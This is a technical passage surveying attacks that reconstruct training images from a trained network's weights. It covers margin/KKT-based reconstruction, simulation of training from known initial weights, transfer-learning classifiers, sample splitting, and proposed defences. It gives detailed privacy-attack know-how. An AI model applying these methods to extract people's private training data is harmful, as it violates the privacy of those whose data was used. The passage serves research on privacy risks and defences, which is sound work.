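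The saving can be much larger for photographs. With 100 CIFAR-10 photographs, r is at most 100, so the number of unknowns falls from 307,200 to at most 10,000. If the photographs are linearly independent, the attacker should also be able to find n by counting the large singular values. Tansley and colleagues found that the subspace attack outperformed the ordinary last-layer attack on CIFAR-10, and they obtained reasonable reconstructions even from networks with five layers. They rescaled the true photographs to length √d before measuring the error, so their scores don't reflect differences in overall contrast.

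The experiments also compared attacks using only the last layer's weights with attacks using all the weights. Using all the weights seemed to help at moderate widths, but at large widths the last layer alone gave lower errors and ran considerably faster. If the equations were exact, adding more of them could not make the training data harder to identify, so the reversal probably comes from a harder search or from errors introduced by using gradients at the final weights.

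### Why the attacker needs the initial weights

The last-layer attack needs the initial weights of the last layer, and the subspace attack also needs W₀.

A rough calculation for the network of width 122,880 suggests that the change made by training is only about 3% as long as the initial weights. The initial weights of each output have variance 1/m, so their squared length is about 1. Training has to correct errors on n points, using feature vectors whose squared length is of order m, so the squared length of the change is of order n/m, or about 0.0008. An attacker with only the final weights would have to find the weighted sum after random initial weights some 35 times as long had been added to it. Making the network wider makes this harder, although a wider network is otherwise easier to attack.

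If a two-layer network starts with a random first layer and all output weights at zero, the last-layer attack needs no secret initial weights.

Descriptions of these attacks often omit that they require the initial weights. *Data Reconstruction* lists the attack of Loo and colleagues among those that work solely from a trained network's parameters, but that attack also uses the initial weights. *Simulating Training Dynamics to Reconstruct Training Data from Deep Neural Networks* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes reconstructing most training samples "from a trained ResNet's parameters", but its algorithm takes both the initial and the final weights as input.

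Tian and colleagues avoid the weighted-sum approximation by repeating the training. They assign labels to images of random noise and train the network on them from the true initial weights. They then compare the direction of the resulting weight change with that of the real one, adjust the images to bring the two closer, and train again. A penalty on abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels adds some prior knowledge about photographs. On 20 photographs, it raised the average SSIM from 0.18 to 0.31.

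This approach should help most when a training point's gradient changes direction during training. When networks were trained on 100 CIFAR-10 photographs, the average cosine between gradients of the same point at different times was 0.95 for a two-layer network of width 4,000, 0.91 at width 200, and 0.60 for ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer residual network.

| Network | Photographs | Average SSIM, Tian and colleagues | Average SSIM, Loo and colleagues |
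|---|---|---|---|
| Three fully connected layers | 100 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| ResNet-18 | 50 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| ResNet-18 | 120 | 0.12 | 0.05 |

These averages are all below 0.4, which Haim and colleagues treat as good for a single image, but Tian and colleagues judge that they recovered about 80 of the 120 photographs. ResNet-18 with ten outputs has about 5,000 weights in its last layer, while 50 photographs contain 153,600 numbers. An attack that also uses the other layers can therefore partially recover the data even when p_L is far below dn.

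Each simulation of training starts from the true initial weights. For the ResNets, these were pre-trained weights, which an attacker might plausibly have. The fully connected networks started from random weights, which the researchers assume the attacker knows. They relax the assumptions that the attacker knows the batch size and the number of photographs. When the true batch size was 20, guesses of 12 and 32 worked about as well, provided the attacker also searched for a suitable learning rate. With 60 candidates for 40 photographs, the attack still recovered the photographs, and the surplus candidates became images with little effect on the weights. The attack has to keep the whole simulated training run in memory, and for 120 photographs it took 15 hours and 22 gigabytes on one graphics card.

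An attack that uses only the final weights works best when the initial weights have become negligible by the end of training. Tian and colleagues note that Buzaglo and colleagues' method therefore needs either very small initial weights or weight decay.

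## Recovering the points on the margin of a trained classifier

Haim and colleagues' attack requires only a classifier's final weights and works on networks whose hidden-layer weights have moved far from their initial values. Its equations come from a theorem about the direction in which the weights grow during training with the logistic loss.

### Homogeneous networks

A network is homogeneous of order k if multiplying all its weights by any positive number c multiplies every output by cᵏ:

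f(x; cθ) = cᵏ f(x; θ)

A two-layer ReLU network without biases is homogeneous of order 2. Doubling its weights doubles each hidden neuron's output and the weight on that output, so the network's output quadruples. Biases in the first layer preserve homogeneity, but biases in later layers or a tanh activation break it.

Rescaling the weights of a homogeneous classifier does not change the sign of its output, so its decisions depend only on the direction of θ. Theorists compare directions using the normalised margin, the smallest value of yᵢ f(xᵢ; θ) over the training set divided by ‖θ‖ᵏ.

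The logistic loss on a training point is log(1 + e^(−q)), where q = y f(x; θ) is positive if the network classifies the point correctly. A point with q ≤ 0 has a loss of at least ln 2, or about 0.69, so the network must classify every point correctly once the total loss over the training set falls below ln 2. Haim and colleagues give this threshold as 1, which is right for the exponential loss e^(−q) but not for the logistic loss, since a misclassified point with q = −0.5 has a logistic loss of 0.97.

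Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, describe what happens after the loss passes the threshold. They study gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The loss tends to zero, the length of θ grows without limit, and a slightly smoothed version of the normalised margin never decreases. They also prove that every limit point of the direction θ/‖θ‖ is the direction of a KKT point of the maximum-margin problem:

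minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ f(xᵢ; θ) ≥ 1 for every training point

Finding the shortest weights that give every point a margin of at least 1 is equivalent to finding the direction with the largest normalised margin.

This result does not guarantee that the direction of the weights converges, and Lyu and Li constructed a smooth homogeneous function on which gradient flow circles forever. Ji and Telgarsky (2020) proved that the direction does converge for homogeneous ReLU networks, and Haim and colleagues combine the two results.

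### The four KKT conditions

At a KKT point there are coefficients λ₁, …, λₙ that satisfy four conditions together with the weights.

| Condition | Formula | Used in the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Stationarity | θ = Σᵢ λᵢ yᵢ ∇f(xᵢ; θ) | Yes |
| Primal feasibility | yᵢ f(xᵢ; θ) ≥ 1 | No |
| Dual feasibility | λᵢ ≥ 0 | Yes |
| Complementary slackness | λᵢ = 0 unless yᵢ f(xᵢ; θ) = 1 | No |

Complementary slackness removes every point off the margin from the stationarity equation. This happens because the logistic loss scales each point's contribution to the gradient by a factor of 1/(1 + e^q), which is close to e^(−q) when q is large. Suppose that in a network of order 2, one point has q = 4 and another has q = 6. The second point's factor is then about 14% of the first's. When the weights have doubled in length, the values of q are 16 and 24, and the second point's factor is only 0.03% of the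 first's. As the weights keep growing, nearly all further growth comes from the points with the smallest q.

A network with two neurons and one-dimensional inputs shows the effect on an attacker. Let f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x, and let the training points be 1 and 3 with label +1 and −1 with label −1. The points 1 and −1 lie on the margin, and with a coefficient of 1 each, their gradients add up to the network's four weights. The point 3 lies beyond the margin, so its coefficient is zero. If it were moved to 2 or 50, the same weights would still satisfy all four conditions, so no attack on these weights could find out where it was.

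A KKT point of a neural network need not have the largest possible margin, because the constraints are not convex in the weights. This doesn't matter for the attack, which only uses equations that hold at every KKT point.

### How close training gets to the limit

Lyu and Li's theorem for gradient flow covers ReLU networks, but their version for gradient descent with ordinary step sizes requires a smooth network, which excludes ReLU. Neither version therefore applies exactly to the ReLU networks that researchers attack, because those are trained with gradient descent.

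Convergence is also very slow. Lyu and Li show that the length of the weights grows like (log T)^(1/k), where T is the sum of the step sizes so far. At a learning rate of 0.01, going from ten thousand steps to a million raises T from 100 to 10,000, which doubles log T. If the formula held exactly, the weights of a three-layer network (k = 3) would grow by only about 26%. In one experiment, they trained a convolutional network on MNIST for 10,000 epochs (passes over the training data) and reached a normalised margin of about 0.00018. When they increased the step size as the loss fell, the margin reached about 0.0012 in the same number of epochs, so ordinary training had stopped well short of the limit.

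Haim and colleagues dealt with this by training their networks for a million epochs and drawing the initial first-layer weights with a standard deviation of 0.0001, roughly a hundredth of the usual scale or less. They found that small initial weights greatly improved the reconstructions, and they conjecture that the direction converges faster when the weights start small.

### Building the attack loss

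The attacker starts with at least 2n candidates x̂ᵢ, whose labels ŷᵢ are fixed at +1 for half of them and −1 for the rest, and adjusts the candidates and their coefficients λ̂ᵢ to minimise

L = ‖θ − Σᵢ λ̂ᵢ ŷᵢ ∇f(x̂ᵢ; θ)‖² + 5 Σᵢ max(−λ̂ᵢ, 0) + prior

The first term is the squared error in the stationarity equation. The second penalises negative coefficients, which violate dual feasibility. The third penalises pixel values outside the range from −1 to 1, and an attacker who knows nothing about the data can drop it.

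Extra candidates don't prevent a loss of zero, because they can have coefficients of zero or split the coefficient of a training point that they duplicate.

The loss omits primal feasibility and complementary slackness because both contain the number 1, which is the margin only after a rescaling that the attacker doesn't know. If the trained weights are c times the KKT point, all outputs are cᵏ times as large, and the margin is cᵏ instead of 1. The gradients are cᵏ⁻¹ times as large, so stationarity still holds if every coefficient is multiplied by c²⁻ᵏ. For a two-layer network, where k = 2, the coefficients don't change.

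Leaving out these conditions discards some information. In the one-dimensional example, the stationarity equation still holds if the point 1 with coefficient 1 is replaced by the point 2 with coefficient 0.5. The outputs on the two contributing points would then be 2 and −1, so the points could not both lie on the margin. An attacker could treat the margin as one more unknown and require all contributing candidates to share it. Haim and colleagues acknowledge that the KKT conditions can be turned into a loss in many other ways, but they found that this simple one worked quite well.

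The reconstruction method needed two adjustments in practice. The gradient of a ReLU network contains the derivative φ′, a step function that is flat almost everywhere, so the search gets no signal about which neurons a candidate should activate. The first adjustment replaces the step with a smooth sigmoid when computing the search direction. The second penalizes coefficients below a small positive minimum instead of below zero, which encourages every candidate to contribute to the sum.

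### The first reconstructions

The first test used 20 points on a circle in the plane, with alternating labels, and a three-layer network with 1,000 neurons in each layer. Starting from 100 random candidates and using no prior, the attack recovered all 20 points with some noise, while model inversion recovered only seven. Haim and colleagues then deleted candidates that had coefficients below 5 or were within 0.03 of another candidate, which removed most of the surplus without using the true data.

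The researchers then trained two networks, each on 500 images and with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons. One learned to separate odd from even MNIST digits and reached 88.0% accuracy on test images. The other separated animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10 and reached 77.6%. Both classified all their training images correctly. The researchers ran the attack 100 times on each network, with random settings for the learning rate, the scale of the starting candidates, the sharpness of the sigmoid and the minimum coefficient. Each run takes about half an hour on one graphics card, so 100 runs take about 50 hours.

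The best 45 reconstructions from each network closely resembled training images, with some noise. By contrast, when the rows of the first-layer weight matrix were displayed as pictures, at most three or four of the 1,000 resembled a training image. As the theorem predicts, the good reconstructions were of images on or near the margin. Larger training sets made reconstruction harder.

The researchers used the true images both to select the best candidates and to improve them. For each training image, they averaged the most similar candidate with others that were nearly as similar. Buzaglo and colleagues, who use almost the same procedure, say this averaging improves the visual quality. A real attacker would have to sort the candidates by eye or find a test that works without the originals.

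The attack also worked in several cases where the theorem's assumptions did not hold. It succeeded on a network with biases in all hidden layers, which is not homogeneous, and on one trained with random batches of 50 images. Reducing training from a million epochs to ten thousand had little effect on reconstruction quality, even for an MNIST network that had not yet fitted all its labels. With standard initial weights, however, the reconstructions from networks trained on 10 or 50 images were noticeably worse.

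### More classes expose more images

With several classes, a point's margin is its score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. The KKT conditions now contain a coefficient for every pair of a training point and a wrong class. Buzaglo and colleagues first searched for all these coefficients, and the attack failed. They then kept only the strongest competing class for each candidate:

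θ ≈ Σᵢ λ̂ᵢ ∇[ f_ŷᵢ(x̂ᵢ; θ) − maxⱼ≠ŷᵢ fⱼ(x̂ᵢ; θ) ]

This leaves one coefficient per candidate, because a point usually lies on the margin with only one wrong class. An earlier version of the work, *Reconstructing Training Data from Multiclass Neural Networks* (Buzaglo, Haim and colleagues, 2023), writes each coefficient as a square plus a small minimum, so it cannot become negative and needs no penalty.

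All the networks in this table have two hidden layers of equal width, and a reconstruction again counts as good if its SSIM is above 0.4.

| Training images | Classes | Width | Weights | Unknowns | Good reconstructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 from CIFAR-10 | 2 | 1,000 | 4.1 million | 1.5 million | 40 |
| 500 from CIFAR-10 | 10 | 1,000 | 4.1 million | 1.5 million | 101 |
| 5,000 from CIFAR-100 | 100 | 10,000 | 132 million | 15.4 million | A few dozen |

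Going from two classes to ten increases the number of weights by only about 0.2%, so the number of equations cannot explain why the attack recovered 2.5 times as many images. Buzaglo and colleagues suggest that the reason is that a classifier with more classes has more margin points. But this can't fully explain when the attack succeeds. In the network trained on 5,000 images, most of the images were on or close to the margin and there were more than eight equations for every unknown, yet the attack recovered only about 1% of the images.

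### Weight decay and other losses

Buzaglo and colleagues also used weight decay to remove the influence of the initial weights. With weight decay, the weighted-sum equation holds approximately once the gradient of the training objective is close to zero. Without it, the gradient also becomes tiny, but the direction of the weights may still be far from any KKT point.

Suitable amounts of weight decay made reconstruction possible from networks trained on 50 images per class with standard initial weights. Some amounts allowed far more images to be reconstructed than the small initial weights used by Haim and colleagues, with little change in test error. Weight decay also put more training images on the margin. It even allowed reconstruction from networks that misclassified some of their training images, although the margin theorem doesn't apply to such networks.

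Random-feature models trained from zero satisfy their weighted-sum equation with or without weight decay. In a network with a trained hidden layer and ordinary initial weights, weight decay makes the equation approximately true.

Weight decay also made the attack work on a convolutional network, where Haim and colleagues had failed. The network had one convolutional layer with 32 channels, followed by a hidden layer of 1,000 neurons. The attack worked with small convolution windows, but at some intermediate window sizes it recovered no images from many of the networks. Buzaglo and colleagues could not explain why.

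The researchers also recovered large parts of the training sets of networks trained with weight decay and either the square loss, the Huber loss (which penalises large errors less steeply) or the average of |f(x) − y|^2.5.

### Small classifiers on top of large pre-trained models

All the networks so far were trained directly on small images, and many classified new images poorly. A more common way to build a classifier from little data is transfer learning. A developer passes each image through a large pre-trained model, which turns it into a list of numbers called an embedding, and trains only a small classifier on the embeddings. In *Reconstructing Training Data From Real-World Models Trained with Transfer Learning*, Oz, Yehudai and colleagues (2024) attacked such classifiers, using two-layer networks with 500 hidden neurons.

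The experiments used 100 photographs per classifier, from collections of food and of wild species, and 768-entry embeddings from four pre-trained models. Seven of the eight two-class classifiers were more than 95% accurate on new photographs, and the eighth reached 85%.

A photograph of 224 × 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so 100 of them contain 15 million, against some 385,000 weights in the classifier. The weights could not determine so many pixels. But the classifier only ever saw the embeddings, which contain 76,800 numbers in total, and there are five weights for each of these. The attack proceeds in two stages:

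1. Recover candidate embeddings from the classifier's weights, using the attack of Haim and colleagues.
2. For each chosen embedding, search for an image that the pre-trained model maps to nearly the same direction.

The second stage compares only directions because the recovered embeddings often had quite different lengths from the true ones. Oz and colleagues say they do not fully understand why. One possible cause is that, in ReLU networks without biases, lengthening an input can be offset by reducing its coefficient.

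Many of the resulting images clearly resemble particular training photographs. Their quality depends on how much of a photograph the embedding preserves and how well the attacker can invert it. Even inverting the true embeddings sometimes gave images that differed from the originals, and some reconstructions looked more like these inverted images than like the photographs. The usual inversion failed for embeddings from CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions, so Oz and colleagues used an image generator instead. The generator produces a natural-looking picture even when the embedding is inaccurate, so a realistic picture is no evidence that the attack has found a real training photograph.

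Inverting one embedding took about 30 minutes, so inverting 25,000 candidates would take almost a year and a half on one graphics card. In their main experiments, the researchers used the true embeddings to choose 40 candidates. They also developed a selection method that doesn't need the training data, which removes one of the least realistic steps in the earlier attacks. The method relies on their observation that good candidates from different runs tend to cluster together. For a classifier trained on food photographs, they divided 25,000 candidates into 1,000 clusters by direction and kept the 45 largest, which held between 100 and 8,000 candidates each. They then inverted the average of each cluster, and many of the results resembled training photographs.

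The attack didn't require unusually long training either. For one classifier, the number of recoverable embeddings began to rise after about 1,000 iterations and levelled off at about 2,000, while test accuracy was still improving at 10,000.

The attack worked poorly on linear classifiers, which have only 768 weights per output. It also worked much worse without weight decay, and convolutional pre-trained models were harder to invert than transformers. Oz and colleagues suggest smaller classifiers, larger training sets and no weight decay as simple defences, but they warn that some of these may reduce accuracy and that better attacks may overcome them.

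### Candidates that get stuck between images

Some networks give the same output for an image and its mirror image. In *On the Reconstruction of Training Data from Group Invariant Networks*, Elbaz, Yehudai and colleagues (2024) built such networks by averaging an ordinary network's output over transformed copies of the input. They prove that, for these networks, replacing any candidate with its mirror image leaves the attack loss unchanged. The proof also covers two-layer networks, although their experiments used networks with two hidden layers.

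The attack often returned something close to the average of an image and its mirror image, which loses much more information than returning the mirror image alone. Elbaz and colleagues prove that a gradient step preserves any symmetry a candidate already has. This doesn't explain why candidates that start as random noise become symmetric, which they leave open. They obtained better results by generating the candidates with an untrained convolutional network, which tends to produce smooth, natural-looking images. For 50 MNIST digits, this lowered the average structural dissimilarity from 0.464 to 0.285.

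A candidate can also get stuck between two training points in ordinary networks. Suppose the gradient at a one-dimensional input x is (1, 2x, x²) and the training points are 1 and −1, each with coefficient 0.5, so the weights are (1, 0, 1). A single candidate at 0 with coefficient 1 gives (1, 0, 0), and the loss is 1. Moving the candidate a little in either direction raises the loss, because the middle entry is no longer zero. Two candidates at η and −η, each with coefficient 0.5, give (1, 0, η²). The middle entries cancel, and the loss falls to zero as η grows to 1.

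*Data Reconstruction* turns this idea into an algorithm called sample splitting:

1. Run gradient descent until the loss is nearly flat.
2. For each candidate, compute a d × d matrix that describes how the loss would change if the candidate split into two.
3. If the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix is sufficiently negative, replace the candidate with two copies, moved a short distance in opposite directions along the corresponding eigenvector, and give each copy half the coefficient.
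4. Return to the first step.

If r is the part of θ that the candidates don't yet explain, the matrix for candidate i is

S(x̂ᵢ) = −2 λ̂ᵢ Σⱼ rⱼ ∇²gⱼ(x̂ᵢ)

where gⱼ is entry j of the candidate's vector and ∇² takes second derivatives with respect to the input. Splitting by a distance η changes the loss by about η²/2 times the eigenvalue. In the example the eigenvalue is −4, so the loss falls by about 2η².

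A theorem in the same work guarantees that the algorithm reaches a point where the gradient is small and the loss doesn't curve sharply downwards in any direction. The proof assumes that the loss has bounded third derivatives, which isn't true for the ReLU networks in the experiments. The point that the algorithm reaches may also be far from the training data.

Adding sample splitting to Loo and colleagues' attack, which uses the initial weights, gave the clearest gains. For networks trained on 100 images, it improved 21 of the 25 selected reconstructions on each of CIFAR-10 and MNIST. The selection included only images whose reconstructions were reasonably good before or after splitting. Poorly reconstructed CIFAR-10 images hardly changed.

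Splitting helped the margin attacks less. With 500 MNIST digits, most reconstructions improved or stayed about the same. With 500 CIFAR-10 photographs, many scores rose but the images remained poor, and for ten-class networks the loss fluctuated so much that the results were inconsistent.

These experiments also showed a problem that a better optimiser might not solve. When the attack of Haim and colleagues ran without splitting on networks trained on 500 images, its loss fell steadily, but the reconstructions improved at first and then drifted away from the training images. An attacker without the training images would see only the falling loss and would not know when to stop. The drift may occur because the trained weights satisfy the stationarity equation only approximately, or because other datasets satisfy it too.

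## Whether the margin equations have only one solution

Two results on two-layer networks seem to conflict on how often datasets other than the training set satisfy a trained classifier's stationarity equation. *Data Reconstruction* proves that the equations determine the margin points if the activation is a power of degree three or more and the neurons are varied enough. Refael and colleagues prove that with ReLU the equations can have infinitely many solutions, some arbitrarily far from the training data.

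### What a squared activation reveals

A network with the activation φ(z) = zᵏ and no biases is homogeneous, so the margin theory applies to it. Write cᵢ = λᵢyᵢ for the signed coefficient of training point i. With k = 2, the stationarity equations for neuron j are

aⱼ = wⱼ · Mwⱼ and wⱼ = 2aⱼ Mwⱼ, where M = Σᵢ cᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ

M is a d × d matrix, and xᵢxᵢᵀ contains the product of every pair of entries of xᵢ. The training data enter the equations only through M, so an attacker can learn at most M. *On Reconstructing Training Data From Bayesian Posteriors and Trained Models* states the general rule that perfect reconstruction is impossible if the model depends on the data only through a summary that is not equivalent to the training set.

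Many datasets share the same M. Suppose (1, 0) and (0, 1) are in the same class and both have a coefficient of 1. Together they contribute the identity matrix to M. Rotating the pair by about 53 degrees gives (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), which also contribute the identity matrix. Every other rotation does too, so there are infinitely many solutions even if the attacker knows the length of every point. When the margin points are linearly independent, M determines the subspace they span but not where they lie in it.

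### From a matrix to a tensor

With k = 3, the equations contain products of three entries of an input instead of two. These products form a tensor, which here is a d × d × d array of numbers:

T = Σᵢ cᵢ xᵢ ⊗ xᵢ ⊗ xᵢ

For example, entry (1, 2, 5) of xᵢ ⊗ xᵢ ⊗ xᵢ is the product of the first, second and fifth entries of xᵢ. Knowing T is equivalent to knowing the polynomial p(u) = Σᵢ cᵢ(xᵢ · u)³ for every vector u, just as knowing M is equivalent to knowing Σᵢ cᵢ(xᵢ · u)² for every u.

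The third power helps because it distinguishes the original pair of points from the rotated pair. The squared inner products with u sum to u₁² + u₂² for both pairs. The cubed inner products sum to u₁³ + u₂³ for (1, 0) and (0, 1), but for (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) the coefficient of u₁³ is 0.6³ − 0.8³ = −0.296 instead of 1.

The proof in *Data Reconstruction* first obtains the tensor from the weights. Define

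F(u) = Σᵢ cᵢ (xᵢ · u)² xᵢ

The stationarity equation for neuron j is wⱼ = 3aⱼF(wⱼ). An attacker who knows wⱼ and aⱼ can therefore compute F(wⱼ) = wⱼ/(3aⱼ). Recovering F from these values is an interpolation problem, like finding a line from two of its points. Each of the d outputs of F is a quadratic polynomial in the entries of u, with N = d(d + 1)/2 unknown coefficients. When d is 2, for instance, the terms are u₁², u₁u₂ and u₂², and three neurons pointing in different directions determine all the coefficients.

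In general, the neurons determine F if the m × m matrix K with entries (wᵢ · wⱼ)² has rank N. This is the rank condition, and it requires at least N neurons. An attacker who has F can compute p(u) = u · F(u), which gives T.

For a power k, N is the binomial coefficient "d + k − 2 choose k − 1":

| Input dimension d | Width needed for k = 3 | Width needed for k = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55 | 220 |
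| 100 | 5,050 | 171,700 |
| 3,072 | 4,720,128 | 4,836,557,824 |

*Data Reconstruction* calls the networks it covers moderately wide. That is fair for d = 10, but a cubic network for CIFAR-10 photographs would need 14.5 billion weights. The condition may require more neurons than necessary. At d = 10, a symmetric tensor has only 220 different entries and each neuron supplies ten numbers, so 22 neurons could be enough by counting alone.

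The result extends to other polynomials of degree three or more, such as z³ + z², because the highest power dominates as the weights grow. Training must first reach a sufficiently low loss.

### Finding the points in the tensor

The next step assumes that the margin points are linearly independent and have length 1. The attacker chooses two random vectors, v₁ and v₂, and uses each to reduce the tensor to a matrix:

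A = Σᵢ cᵢ (xᵢ · v₁) xᵢxᵢᵀ

B = Σᵢ cᵢ (xᵢ · v₂) xᵢxᵢᵀ

The attacker can compute both matrices from T without knowing the points. Both are sums of the same matrices xᵢxᵢᵀ with different weights. If there are d margin points, A is invertible, and BA⁻¹ multiplies each xᵢ by the ratio of xᵢ · v₂ to xᵢ · v₁, so the margin points are eigenvectors of BA⁻¹. With probability 1 all the ratios differ, so no other direction is an eigenvector. With fewer margin points, the same calculation works inside the subspace they span.

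For example, take the points (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) with coefficients of 1, and let v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (1, 1). Then BA⁻¹ has rows (1, 1) and (0, 7/3). It leaves (1, 0) unchanged and multiplies (0.6, 0.8) by 7/3.

The published proof needs two corrections. First, it computes each coefficient by evaluating the tensor at the recovered point, which is correct only if the points are perpendicular. In the example, this gives 1 + 0.6³ = 1.216 for the point (1, 0) instead of 1. Solving a linear system for all the coefficients together avoids the error. Second, the proof doesn't account for the fact that an eigenvector's sign is arbitrary. With a cubic activation, −x with the opposite label contributes the same to the tensor as x with its own label. With k = 4, the sign of x has no effect. The attacker therefore recovers each point only up to its sign.

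### Neurons that stay in the span of the data

The rank condition conflicts with another consequence of stationarity. F(wⱼ) is a weighted sum of margin points, so every neuron lies in the subspace they span. With s linearly independent margin points, the rank of K is therefore at most s(s + 1)/2, however wide the network is. For 100 photographs this limit is 5,050, but the condition requires a rank of 4,720,128. At most d points can be linearly independent, so the theorem as stated applies only when there are exactly d margin points.

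An attacker can avoid this problem by working inside the subspace that the neurons span. If this subspace has dimension s and the margin points also lie in it, s coordinates describe each point, and the required rank falls to s(s + 1)/2. For 100 photographs the network then needs 5,050 neurons, about a thousandth of the original number. But the weights don't guarantee that the points lie in the subspace, because they could have components outside it that cancel in every equation. The attacker could rule this out if they knew that the number of margin points equals the subspace's dimension.

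It is also unclear whether training produces neurons that are varied enough. Stationarity makes F(wⱼ) a multiple of wⱼ, which is possible only for certain directions of wⱼ. If the margin points are perpendicular and have equal signed coefficients, a neuron can point only along a sum of one or more of them, or directly away from such a sum. For (1, 0) and (0, 1), the possible directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the rank condition requires neurons along all three. A neuron along (1, 0) would reveal that training point directly, whatever the rank. *Data Reconstruction* doesn't test the rank condition on trained networks, because its experiments are about sample splitting.

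The theorem covers only exact solutions of the equations. *Data Reconstruction* leaves approximate recovery to future work but conjectures that some points may be recoverable from narrower networks if their components of the tensor are well separated from the rest.

### Merging and splitting points in a ReLU network

An activation region is a set of inputs on which the same ReLU neurons are active. Within a region, the gradient of a two-layer network with respect to its parameters changes linearly with the input. For an active neuron, the gradient's entries are wⱼ · x + bⱼ for the output weight, aⱼx for the first-layer weights and aⱼ for the bias. The gradient at a weighted average of two inputs in the same region is therefore the same weighted average of their gradients. Refael and colleagues use this to turn one solution of the stationarity equation into others.

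Two points in the same region and class can merge into their weighted average, whose coefficient is the sum of theirs. If their coefficients are 0.3 and 0.1, the new point is 75% the first and 25% the second, with a coefficient of 0.4.

A point x with coefficient λ can also split into two points, in any direction ν:

x + αν with coefficient λβ/(α + β)

x − βν with coefficient λα/(α + β)

Both new points must lie in the same region as x and have the same class. An attacker who knows n can't rule out such changes, because merging two points and then splitting the merged point in another direction leaves the number of points the same.

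Merging and splitting preserve everything the attack loss measures, but they may move points off the margin. If the network's output rises in the direction ν, one of the new points has an output above the margin and the other below it. An attacker who required every contributing point to have the same margin could reject such a split.

Some splits pass this test too. The stationarity equation puts every wⱼ in the span of the margin points. If these points do not span the whole input space, some direction is perpendicular to all of them and therefore to every wⱼ. Moving an input in that direction doesn't change any neuron's activity, so the output stays the same. Refael and colleagues conclude that every point can split into two points arbitrarily far away, all exactly on the margin. This holds whenever there are fewer than d margin points, so the theorem covers any two-layer network that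 has reached the limit on 500 CIFAR-10 photographs.

The smallest example has one neuron with w = (1, 0), output weight a = 1 and no bias. Its output is ReLU(x₁), where x₁ is the first coordinate of the input. If the only training point is (1, 0) with label +1, the stationarity equations hold with λ = 1:

a = λ ReLU(w · x) = 1

w = aλx = (1, 0)

Suppose we replace the training point with two points, (1, t) and (1, −t), each with coefficient 1/2. The output on both points is 1, so the equation for a still holds. The equation for w also holds, because the second coordinates cancel. This is true for any t, so the weights contain no information about t.

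### When the equations hold only approximately

Real training stops before the limit, and a large dataset may fill the whole input space. Refael and colleagues prove that points can still split, but only up to a certain distance. Suppose the error in the stationarity equation has length ε, and ν is a direction of length 1 in which every training point has a component of size at most γ. Then x can split along ν by at least

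minⱼ |wⱼ · x + bⱼ| / (ε + γ |aⱼ| Σᵢ λᵢ)

without leaving its region, though the new points must also keep the class of x. The numerator measures how far neuron j is from switching on or off at x, and the denominator limits how strongly the neuron can respond to movement along ν. The distance is large if the data are nearly flat in some direction and training has come close to the limit. When γ is zero, it grows without bound as ε shrinks.

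Refael and colleagues infer that longer training makes a network less vulnerable to this attack. Their theorem shows only that distant solutions exist, not that a search will find them, and neither of their experiments varies the length of training. Buzaglo and colleagues' results with weight decay suggest the opposite. A suitable penalty makes the weighted-sum equation more accurate, and it allowed the attack to recover more images.

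Two points can be merged only if they have identical activation patterns. Refael and colleagues do not report how often two training photographs share a pattern in a network with 1,000 neurons, so it is hard to say how much merging contributes to the blends that attacks return.

### Experiments with weaker prior knowledge

To test whether the attack relies on prior knowledge, Refael and colleagues changed what the attacker knew about the range of the data. In their experiment with 500 random points on a sphere, this knowledge determined only how far from the centre the search started. Each point's label was the sign of its first coordinate, and training ran for 500,000 epochs, to a loss of 10⁻⁷. The 500 points cannot span 784 dimensions, so in the exact limit the theorem would guarantee distant solutions.

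Reconstructions were worse when the search started further from the true sphere, which is good evidence that the attack depends on its starting point. But no run came close to zero loss, so the experiment doesn't show that the search reached any of the solutions in the theorem.

The other experiment added a constant to every pixel of the training photographs for the CIFAR-10 network of Haim and colleagues. The attacker didn't know about the shift and used no penalty on pixel values. With a shift of 0.5, the reconstructions kept only vague features of a few photographs and looked like averages of several. With a shift of 5, the attack failed completely. Refael and colleagues therefore suggest adding a secret constant to the training data as a defence.

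They changed each first-layer bias from bⱼ to bⱼ − wⱼ · u, where u is the shift, instead of retraining the network on shifted photographs. With this change, the network gives the same output for a shifted photograph as it gave for the original. They argue that this is equivalent to training after shifting both the data and the initial weights.

The stationarity equations show that editing a trained network's bias to offset a shift in the data isn't equivalent to training on the shifted data. Suppose a network with one neuron and a bias is trained on the single number 1. Its first-layer equations are w = aλx and b = aλ, so w = b. If the training point moves to 2, the equations require w = 2b. Editing the bias leaves w unchanged and changes b to b − w = 0, which does not satisfy w = 2b. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the shifted photographs likewise do not satisfy the edited network's equations.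 The attack may have failed partly for this reason, and not just because the attacker lacked prior knowledge.

A network that was really trained on shifted data might reveal the shift. Each row of the first layer would satisfy

wⱼ = bⱼu + a weighted sum of the unshifted inputs

An attacker could look for a vector u that appears in every row in proportion to the bias. In the example with one neuron, w/b equals the shifted training point exactly. Nobody has tested this on a larger network, but Refael and colleagues acknowledge that their defence does not provably prevent reconstruction, since an attacker may be able to infer the range of the data from the model.

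Runkel, Gandikota and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Reconstruction*, also found that every attack they tested depended strongly on the starting images. They tested earlier attacks and a new one, which nests one optimisation problem inside another, on affine networks and networks with one hidden layer. Random starts could produce images that looked like valid training photographs but were not in the training set. They conclude that an attacker who reconstructs natural images cannot yet tell whether those images were in the training set.

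For affine networks, it is unsurprising that the equations have more than one solution, since a linear model's weights reveal only a weighted sum of its inputs. For other networks, the attacker may have some evidence about which candidates are real training images. Oz and colleagues found that good candidates from different random starts tended to cluster, so an image that many independent runs return is more credible than one that appears once.

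### One-dimensional inputs

Smorodinsky, Vardi and Safran (2024) prove in *Provable Privacy Attacks on Trained Shallow Neural Networks* that if each input is a single number, an attack on a ReLU network can succeed without prior knowledge of the data's range, as long as the attacker knows the size of the margin. Such a network's output is a piecewise linear function of the input x, with a kink at −bⱼ/wⱼ for each neuron.

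With one neuron and one training point, the function is zero on one side of the kink and a sloping line on the other. It reaches the margin at only one place, which must be the training point.

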